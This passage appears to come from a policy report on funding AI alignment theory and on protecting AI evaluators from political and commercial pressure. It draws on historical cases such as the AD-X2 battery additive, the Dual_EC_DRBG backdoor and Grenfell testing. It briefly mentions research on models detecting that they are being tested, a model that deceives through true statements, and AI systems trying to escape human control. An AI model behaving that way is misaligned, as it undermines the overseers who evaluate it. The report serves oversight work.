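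Their fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. The winners also include LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

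Some of the work is experimental. A two-year grant pays for five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Germany to study how models detect that someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately concentrates on areas that AISI thought the AI safety community underrated.

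Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. An independent panel made the final assessment, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but it illustrates how few senior people can advise a funder without also being candidates for its money.

UK AISI's grant terms suit experimental work better than theory. *How to apply* set a default grant length of one year and a usual maximum of two. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and it scored applications partly on whether they would have "clear, tangible outputs". An experimental team can promise to finish a dataset by June, but a theorist working on debate in 2020 could hardly have promised to repair it by 2021, since the repair took four more years even for a limited class of problems. Payment in arrears is also hard on a new nonprofit with no savings.

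In February 2026 the government said a second funding round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A young mathematician who leaves another field for alignment needs to know funding will last more than one year, whereas an economist can work on it for a year between other projects.

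### Bush and Rothschild

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research, made the best-known case for letting scientists choose their own problems. *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, proposed a national foundation that would pay universities for basic research and let them decide its scope and methods. The foundation would run no laboratories and could promise money for several years at a time. Bush suggested $33.5 million for the first year, rising to $122.5 million by the fifth. The report warned that, under pressure for immediate results, "applied research invariably drives out pure", much as Holmström and Milgrom's model later predicted.

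Congress took five years to create the foundation, partly because President Truman vetoed a version whose director wouldn't have answered to the president. When the National Science Foundation opened, it had $225,000 for its first year. By then the navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were paying for much of university science. American researchers could therefore take a proposal that one agency disliked to another, which protected their freedom in a way Bush hadn't planned.

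Some evidence suggests that patient funding works. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for five years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on NIH grants for specific projects. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. The institute didn't choose them at random, though, and may have been good at spotting people who were about to do well.

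Britain tried giving more control over research to those who would use the results. In 1971 Lord Rothschild, a former head of research at Shell who ran the government's policy unit, proposed that departments act as customers for applied research, deciding what they needed and paying contractors to do the work. He left pure research with the research councils, the bodies that fund university science, and wanted contractors to get a surcharge of about 10% for research of their own choosing. The government published the proposal alongside a report by the chemist Frederick Dainton, who wanted to keep the councils' budgets intact. Dainton used the term "strategic" for research that serves a practical purpose even though no one knows in advance which results will matter. Alignment theory fits that description well and is neither pure nor applied research in Rothschild's sense.

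The government accepted most of Rothschild's plan in 1972. By 1975/76 it had moved about £20 million a year from three research councils to departments, with about £10 million from agriculture, £5.5 million from medicine and £4.5 million from environmental science. The Medical Research Council (MRC) lost about a quarter of its budget and had to win it back as commissions from the health department.

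The health department had few staff who could judge biomedical research. Its officials knew that more old people would need care, for example, but they couldn't turn that into a programme for a biochemistry laboratory. They set up committees to decide what to commission, and largely ended up paying the MRC for work it would have done anyway. Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel, who studied the department closely, described in 1983 how hard officials had found it to state their needs as research questions. The department gave the money back to the MRC in 1981, but went on commissioning studies of how to run health services, which its officials understood much better.

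Agriculture kept the customer arrangement, but in the late 1980s the ministry stopped commissioning much of the research that it thought farmers and food companies should pay for, and the institutes that depended on this work lost staff. Even a knowledgeable customer can change its mind about what to fund, and a laboratory that took decades to build may not survive the change.

### Doing theory or paying for it

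AISI has some expertise in alignment theory because some of its staff have worked on it. A theorist at AISI can hear about a strange test result the next morning and can explain to a minister what a proof doesn't cover. But working in government does little to help a theorist write proofs, and a manager may reassign the theorist to finish a late test report.

Grants let AISI work with researchers who wouldn't take a job there. A professor of economics at Yale is unlikely to join the British civil service but may spend part of a year on a problem AISI has described well. If the idea fails, AISI can end the grant without having to find the professor other work.

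AISI's in-house capacity has also turned out to be fragile. In 2026 Irving and other members of its alignment team left to start Resolution, a nonprofit for theory and experiments, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving, so the move doesn't show that government is a bad place for theorists. Resolution's founders say they didn't join a developer because they might need to warn the public loudly and feared being drawn into the developers' narrow set of strategies. Neither reason counts against AISI. But the alignment team had also run the Alignment Project, so AISI lost both theorists and people experienced in judging theory.

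Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to fund research, so that its technical staff have time for work that others can't do. Funding does take up staff time. Each shortlisted applicant to the Alignment Project worked with an AISI "research sponsor" for four weeks. If sponsors spent one day a week on each of the 101 proposals, they spent 404 working days in total, or nearly two years of one person's time, not counting the first sift or any supervision of the winners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI set a research agenda with ARIA on subjects such as verification, helping to choose priorities and lending its experts.

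The reply is that hardly any other public funder knows the field. A general research council could find a mathematician to check a proof about debate, but the mathematician might not know whether the assumptions resemble any real AI system. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a similar case for AISI, citing its coalition of partners, its experience with grants and its pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. OpenAI was explaining its own donation, so it had a reason to praise the recipient, although it had no say in choosing the projects. Britain's health department is an example of the problems that can arise when a funder lacks this knowledge.

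ARIA is at least a partial exception. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the Alignment Project's starting budget with the much larger £59 million budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The programme funds work in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to check software. ARIA's expertise covers only part of alignment theory, but it still weakens the argument that AISI has to do everything itself.

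Private money has also grown quickly. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has since awarded Resolution alone $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full award is about £119 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. AISI can't match that speed or scale, and it has less reason to try. A public programme is more valuable for ideas that one large private funder doesn't like.

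The sensible compromise is for AISI to keep a few theorists who can state problems and judge proposals, and for ARIA or UK Research and Innovation to handle applications, contracts and payments. That would answer most of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's objection without repeating the health department's mistake. It would work only if AISI could replace the people it has lost.

### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

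Funders have to decide how many approaches to support. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do badly if each member sensibly chooses the most promising method. Suppose ten teams can work on either of two approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable, and approach B has a 30% chance. If an approach is workable, each team that tries it has a 50% chance of making it succeed.

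| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% |

A tenth team working on approach A adds almost nothing, because if the other nine fail, A is probably unworkable. That team would add much more by being the first to work on approach B, even though every team would be right to think A is more promising.

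Kitcher argued that ambition can help divide teams well between approaches. Suppose the teams on a successful approach share the credit equally. With all ten on A, each can expect about 6% of the credit for A, while a team that moved alone to B could expect 15% of the credit for B. Teams keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, which is close to the best division. A funder can encourage this by rewarding success on an unpopular approach as generously as success on a popular one. The calculation assumes that the two approaches fail for unrelated reasons and that someone can estimate the odds reasonably well. In alignment, people disagree widely about the odds, which is a further reason not to base the whole division on one estimate.

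Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds that researchers may give up on a good idea too soon because they share results quickly. In Zollman's model, scientists repeatedly choose the method that looks best given their own results and their neighbours'. For example, three groups might each make five attempts with a new method that works 60% of the time, when the old one works 50% of the time. Each group drops the new method if it worked in less than half of the attempts the group knows about. If the groups pool all 15 attempts, there is a 21% chance that they all drop it. If each group sees only its own five, each has a 32% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is only 3%. A group that continues can eventually show the others that the new method is better.

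Groups that never shared anything would keep repeating one another's mistakes, so the delay should be temporary. Zollman also found that very stubborn scientists in a poorly connected community do worse because they take too long to agree. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) reran the model with other settings and found that slow communication helped mainly when the methods were hard to tell apart and evidence was scarce. Alignment theory fits those conditions fairly well, but nobody has measured how they affect real groups of alignment researchers.

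Resolution's founders are instead betting on bringing researchers from several areas into one place. This is partly because, if superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that exchange ideas every six months would have few exchanges before then. They also expect the approaches to fill gaps in one another. Learning theory, for example, might show whether practical training can ever reach the honest behaviour that debate theory predicts. To keep the approaches distinct, Resolution plans to give each research director control over hiring and research direction. But all the directors will report to Irving and initially depend on one funder, so at least some public money should go to people who disagree with both Irving and that funder.

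### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems now prove major theorems, which changes the value of a theorist's time. Resolution's founders cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which AI helped to disprove. It dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They argue that choosing what to prove is harder to automate than proving it, and that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

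A poor definition can make a correct proof useless. Suppose a theorist defines an honest model as one that never states anything it considers false, and an AI system proves that some training method always produces honest models. A computer can confirm every step of the proof, but a model that meets the definition could still deceive a customer by choosing true statements that mislead.

Cryptographers have dealt with this kind of problem before. An early definition of secure encryption required that an eavesdropper be unable to recover the message, but a system could meet that standard while revealing half of it. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition, which requires that the encrypted message not help an eavesdropper work out anything about its contents. Goldwasser now advises the Alignment Project. RESI, a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers,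 hopes to define AI safety goals with similar precision and prove which of them are impossible.

The debate result also depended on choosing a good concept. Li and colleagues noticed that the stability Brown-Cohen had defined for debate was equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in another part of computer science. They could then find the probability with which Bob should pick each claim by solving a standard optimisation problem. An AI system might well have found the proof if someone had asked it the right question.

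A review panel no longer has to spend weeks checking steps that a computer can check, and can instead ask whether the assumptions would hold in a real system and what a developer would do differently if the theorem were true. Small grants for stating a problem well, without promising to solve it, would be worth trying. Resolution's founders want both experiments and proofs to screen out false progress. They aren't confident that automated research will succeed in time, because some mistakes in choosing a direction are very hard to catch.

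Now that AI models can produce proofs with little effort, theory also depends more on the developers. A theorist used to need little more than time and colleagues, and OpenAI could fairly say that developers had no advantage in many kinds of inquiry. Now a theorist with the strongest model and the most computing time may get much further, and the developers have new models months before anyone else. Resolution expects that they may refuse to share unreleased models with outsiders who lack good security. AISI has early access to many leading models and offices where it can protect them, so it could invite outside theorists to use them there. Providing that access would be a better reason for AISI to be involved in theory than its grant money.

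People usually learn to choose good research problems by working for years with someone who has that skill, often proving minor results along the way. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, and its founders worry that it will draw away the experienced people who might have taught them. Universities are still the main place to get that training. A public funder could pay for doctoral and postdoctoral posts of four or five years, long enough for a young theorist to choose a bad problem, find out why it was bad and choose a better one.

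## Keeping an evaluator's findings free of political and commercial pressure

An evaluator's report can delay a product or embarrass a minister, while a proof about debate as an alignment method is unlikely to cost anyone money. The people a report inconveniences often control the evaluator's budget, access or future work. They rarely need to change a result, because they can more easily block its publication or prevent the test. Ministers, security agencies, customers, developers and donors apply pressure in different ways, so a safeguard against one may not work against another.

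### A battery additive and a dismissed director

In 1947 Jess Ritchie, an Oakland businessman, began selling a powder called AD-X2, which he said would double or triple the life of a car battery. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had studied such additives since the 1920s and warned in 1931 that they didn't work. Ritchie asked the bureau to exempt AD-X2 from the warning. It declined because it judged types of product rather than brands and normally tested commercial goods only when another agency asked.

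Ritchie turned to politicians, and more than 20 senators became involved over three years, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, a history on NIST's website. In 1950 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, asked for a test, and the bureau broke with its policy and named AD-X2 as ineffective. In May 1952 the bureau's new director, Allen Astin, personally supervised another test, using a procedure that Ritchie had said would show the powder's merits. Astin later testified that even Ritchie couldn't tell the treated batteries from the untreated ones, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

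Many customers sincerely believed in the powder. *Political currents* (Martin, 2025) gives the explanation that the bureau's scientists favoured. The instructions told customers to clean the terminals, top up and stir the liquid, and charge the battery slowly, and these steps alone could revive a weak battery. Customers had no untreated battery that had received the same care for comparison, so the powder seemed to have caused the improvement.

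Ritchie then obtained a test from Harold Weber, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weber used much weaker acid than a real battery contains and found a few small differences, such as treated batteries staying cooler while charging. He wrote that the differences probably didn't matter to a battery's performance or lifespan, according to Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025). Ritchie leaked the results anyway to his allies in Congress, who presented them as proof that the bureau had bungled its tests. An MIT spokesman later told Congress that MIT had not shown the additive to work, but the bureau's staff had been caught unprepared and needed time to analyse Weber's report.

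Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 after promising to help small businesses. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, oversaw the bureau and had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. In February the Post Office relied on the bureau's tests to issue a fraud order that stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Weeks persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the order. On 24 March the Commerce Department asked Astin to resign, and Weeks explained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

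Scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff, more than a tenth, said they would leave with Astin. Losing them would have hurt the Pentagon, because the bureau did a lot of testing for the armed forces. Distillations reports that Eisenhower ordered Weeks to back down. The bureau's visiting committee, a panel of outside experts that Congress had created to oversee it, also demanded Astin's return. Martin found that some of its members had doubted Astin was the right director and had considered using the affair to replace him, but changed their minds once they saw that the bureau's independence was at stake. On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences investigated.

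At Senate hearings in June, Astin argued that a laboratory test was more practical than a trial on working vehicles, because a laboratory could keep everything the same except the additive. The chairman, Edward Thye, couldn't believe that so many businessmen had bought the powder repeatedly for no reason. Thye eventually said he would like Astin as a friend, but the committee's report treated the additive's value as an open question.

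Weeks announced on 21 August that Astin would remain director. In the autumn the Academy's committee of 11 scientists called the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). A second committee reviewed the bureau's other work, and the government soon moved the bureau's weapons research to the military. But the Post Office cancelled the fraud order, saying that it couldn't prove Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone and citing the Senate committee's view that the question was unresolved. Weeks never officially accepted the bureau's finding. Sales of AD-X2 collapsed over the next few years, which may mean that customers gave the science more weight than the government did.

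The protests saved Astin's job, but they did not oblige anyone to act on the bureau's tests. The fraud order also depended on Ritchie's intentions, which no battery test could establish. An AI evaluator can be in the same position if it shows that a model helps people make weapons but no one has the legal power to delay the release. Before the test, the evaluator and the minister should agree on which decision the result will inform and what other evidence that decision needs.

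Astin was also lucky in some ways. The bureau was large, the Pentagon needed it, and it had published its findings, so physicists across the country could judge them. A small evaluator can't rely on a mass resignation. It needs protection in place before a dispute begins, such as a law that fixes the director's term and requires a minister to give Parliament or Congress reasons for a dismissal. It should also announce publication dates in advance, as official statisticians do. Since 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics has stopped showing ministers most of its figures before publication, which leaves them little chance to ask for changes.

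### Advice from a security agency

Evaluators rely on security agencies for classified information about threats. NIST received similar help with encryption and recommended a method that the agency advising it may have been able to break.

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. The method uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator multiplies Q by its secret state, s, and releases most of the digits that describe the result. It then uses sP to produce its next secret state.

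The standard didn't show how anyone had chosen P and Q. Suppose the person who did so had picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. That person could take the point sQ from the generator's output and calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the next secret state and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

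Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse the NSA of keeping such a number, because outsiders had no way to find out whether it had one. NIST left the method in its standard for six more years. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but products had to use the published ones to get federal certification.

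In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST quickly advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it from its recommendations the next year. In 2015, the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers then found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q, a constant in Dual_EC_DRBG, which made a weakness that might have served the NSA useful to someone else.

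NIST asked its visiting committee to review how it developed encryption standards. The committee consulted seven outside experts, some of whom criticised NIST for deferring to the NSA. In its July 2014 report, the committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST later wrote down its procedures for developing the standards, including how it would consult the public and acknowledge the NSA's contributions. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and it would be foolish not to, given the NSA's expertise.

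AISI should follow the same advice when an intelligence agency suggests a threat or supplies a test. An agency that uses software flaws for spying may not want an evaluator to draw attention to a model that can find them. At least one AISI specialist should understand each test well enough to refuse it, and AISI's records should show what the agency contributed. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because the standard was public. Nobody outside government can examine a secret test that way, so AISI would need a few reviewers who have security clearance but don't work for the agency that supplied the test.

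### When the customer pays for the test

The British government founded what became the Building Research Establishment (BRE) in 1921 and privatised it in 1997. A charitable foundation took ownership, so BRE had no shareholders demanding dividends. But it needed income, and got some of it from manufacturers who paid it to test their products.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through cladding panels containing polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. In its final report, published in September 2024, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick concluded that much of BRE's fire testing of external walls since 1991 suffered from unprofessional conduct, poor oversight and a lack of scientific rigour. BRE had sometimes advised manufacturers on how to meet the criteria it was testing them against, and the inquiry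 found that it had sacrificed rigour to its commercial interests.

One test involved Celotex, which made most of the insulation later used on the tower. In early 2014 a wall containing the insulation failed a large fire test at BRE. In May Celotex tested a second wall, with fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, and it passed. BRE's report of the test didn't mention the boards. Celotex then marketed the insulation for use on tall buildings.

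Privatisation can't fully explain the problems, because the inquiry traced them back to 1991, six years before the sale. In 2001 BRE tested panels similar to Grenfell's for the government, and they burned violently. Officials kept the results confidential and didn't tighten the rules. The inquiry found that, after the sale, the government had sought narrower advice from BRE on fire safety and had sometimes ended investigations before they reached a conclusion. A government can therefore suppress a finding as a paying customer, even after it has sold the laboratory.

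The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a regulator the full testing history of any product that needs a certificate, including the failures. The same rule would be valuable if private firms start to test AI models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a test at any one firm. If the results are independent, a developer that tries five firms and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of announcing a pass. A reader who saw all five results would probably reach a different conclusion.

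The inquiry also wanted a single regulator to take over product testing and certification. In 2025 the government accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations but rejected this part, arguing that a regulator that tested products would have a new conflict of interest. Another solution is to change how the tester gets paid. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tried this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution.

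A government could collect fees from AI developers and assign testing firms in the same way. The repeat measurements probably mattered a lot in Gujarat, but they are harder to arrange when two competent graders can disagree about an answer, which is a reason to use the scheme first for tests with clear scores.

### When another government controls access

The UK government funds AISI, but the models AISI most wants to test belong to American companies. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before AISI did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 by then, saying it was coordinating with the US government to expand access, which suggests the company wasn't acting entirely on its own.

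On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, so developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. AISI later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

The White House had a plausible reason for the request. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can put government computers at risk, and officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. There were no reports that they wanted AISI to reach a particular conclusion. But the next time AISI finds something embarrassing about an American model, its director will know that Washington can interrupt access to the next one. That could make AISI more cautious about publishing, even if no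 one threatens it.

Parliament can't fully solve this problem. A British law could require a test before a developer sells a model in Britain, but the developer could then release it later in Britain than elsewhere. An agreement between the British and US governments would be more useful. It could let AISI staff test a model at a secure American site during the US review, and set a date after which the developer may share the model directly. Either government could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly instead of through a quiet request to two companies.

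### The American centre moves closer to the White House

The US government's own evaluator has also come under closer political control. Its new director, Collin Burns, left within a week in April 2026. Sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because of a previous job at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

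In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to its science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters, citing The Information, added that the commerce secretary had invited that adviser and director six months earlier to help run the centre (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now reported informally to a White House office, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

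The move might help the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. Being closer could help the centre's warnings reach the president, and even an independent evaluator is of little use if its warnings never do. Powerful patrons might also get the centre more money. Its budget is only about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News.

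Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the evaluator's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so, but such evidence is much harder to obtain now that publication has ended. In 1953 physicists could defend the bureau's tests because they had read about them, but outsiders can't tell whether an official has softened a report they have never seen. The White House has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

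Some of the centre's results would be dangerous to publish. A law could let officials withhold specified details on security grounds but still require a short public summary of every test within, say, 60 days of a model's release, so that officials couldn't hide the fact that the test had taken place. Congress would receive the full version.

### Evaluators inside the developers

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. This makes the evaluator less dependent on what the developer chooses to show it, but the developer still decides whom to admit and has some control over which findings are released.

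Older arrangements could be very restrictive. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the report. Approval power gives the company a veto, and even if the company never uses it, readers can't know what the evaluator would have written without it.

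Anthropic agreed to better terms in October. It gave six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

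In November OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). All four can publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. If the agreed scope covers only the developer's claims, an assessor may be unable to report a danger the developer never mentioned.

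| Arrangement | What the developer may do | What the assessor may do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of an OpenAI model, June 2026 | Approve or block the report | Disclose that OpenAI had this power |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redact non-public information, but not veto conclusions | Disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request a delay | Publish independently within an agreed scope |

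In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. The right to describe a redaction is valuable because, without it, readers would have assumed that the remaining evidence was all there was.

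They still couldn't check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write good standards. When most of the evidence stays secret, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is more impartial, but it doesn't help other scientists find the evaluator's mistakes.

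SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't impartial enough. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

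After this essay, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence against the view that it will simply endorse what the company says. The objection about revocable access still stands, because METR might behave differently when a finding could end the arrangement, and one set of reports can't rule that out.

Better contracts would reduce some of this pressure. A developer could agree to give six months' notice before ending access, and to publish its reasons. Any delay in publishing a report should have a fixed limit, because a report that appears after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. The assessor could also send an unredacted copy to a state evaluator. Most of Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep information from competitors, and that reason doesn't apply to officials with secure offices. Companies might resist for fear of leaks, and an American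 company might need the US government's approval to send such a report to Britain.

### What each legal form protects against

Contracts and publication rules have to suit the evaluator's type of organisation. Five types are realistic, and each leaves someone with power over the evaluator.

| Legal form | Example | Main protection | Who can still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a government department | AISI | It doesn't depend on fees from developers | Ministers |
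| Arm's-length public body | Office for Budget Responsibility | Ministers can't direct its findings | Whoever sets its budget or can change the law |
| US federally funded research centre | National Cybersecurity FFRDC | Strict limits on commercial interests | The agency that sponsors it |
| University institute | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Researchers' freedom to publish | Donors and companies that provide access |
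| Donor-funded nonprofit | METR | Ministers don't appoint its staff or set its budget | Donors and companies that provide access |

An evaluator inside a government department has the quickest route to ministers and secret information, but those ministers can replace its head, change its priorities or decide not to publish a report. An arm's-length body is a public organisation with its own leadership and some legal separation from ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010, shows how strong that separation can be. The law requires it to work objectively, transparently and impartially, and gives it a right to the government information it needs. A committee of MPs can veto the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. Parliament could give AISI similar protection, but the Office's right of access covers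 only information the government already holds, so a law for AISI would also need to include a power to obtain information from companies.

The American government sponsors federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which fall between public laboratories and contractors. An FFRDC does long-term work for an agency, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it. The nonprofits RAND and MITRE run such centres. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE has operated since 2014.

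Because these centres can see secret government data and companies' trade secrets, section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, sets unusually strict terms for them. A centre must "operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and be free of organisational conflicts of interest, meaning other work that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. It may not use its special access to compete with private companies, and it generally can't bid against them for other federal contracts. It must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The sponsor can agree to support the centre for up to five years at a time and must review whether it is still needed before renewing.

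These terms would have prevented some of BRE's problems. An FFRDC that tested AI models could hardly sell developers advice on how to pass. The rule also lets developers show the centre their trade secrets with less fear of creating a rival. Defence companies thought they had the same protection with DERA. But the rule offers little protection from the sponsor. If the administration wanted to keep a finding quiet, it could use the contract's terms on publication or tell the centre that renewal was in doubt.

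A university can usually offer more freedom to publish. American universities commonly let a corporate sponsor delay a paper by a month or two to protect patents or remove confidential data, but they don't let it suppress the results. This protection only works if the university enforces it. In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at a Toronto teaching hospital, became worried that a drug she was testing was losing its effect in some patients. The manufacturer, Apotex, ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she disclosed the risk. The University of Toronto was discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time. An independent inquiry in 2001 concluded that neither the hospital nor the university had supported her effectively. A university that hopes for money or computing power from an AI developer could also be tempted not to defend its researchers.

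Donors can influence a nonprofit without asking for any change to a report. If a nonprofit gets 60% of its income from one foundation, its director has to consider what that foundation will think when choosing subjects, and may never propose a project that would annoy it. Much of the private money for alignment research comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2017 Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in an agreement that put one of Coefficient Giving's leaders on OpenAI's board. These ties don't show that a donor has changed a finding, but they do mean that an evaluator should publish its donors' names and their stakes in the companies it tests.

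An endowment would give a nonprofit more freedom, but at a 4% annual return, an evaluator that spends £5 million a year would need £125 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's award to Resolution. A cheaper option is to limit any one donor to perhaps a third of the budget and to ask for five-year grants that come up for renewal in different years. The evaluator could then lose its largest donor after an unwelcome report and still have the money to publish the next one.

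## Deciding which work to do twice

An evaluator with secure funding and the right to publish can still make an honest mistake. Having somebody else repeat the work is one way to catch it, but this takes time that a specialist could spend looking for a danger nobody has tested for. Whoever pays for the repeat should therefore have some idea of how many extra faults it will find.

### The case for overlap

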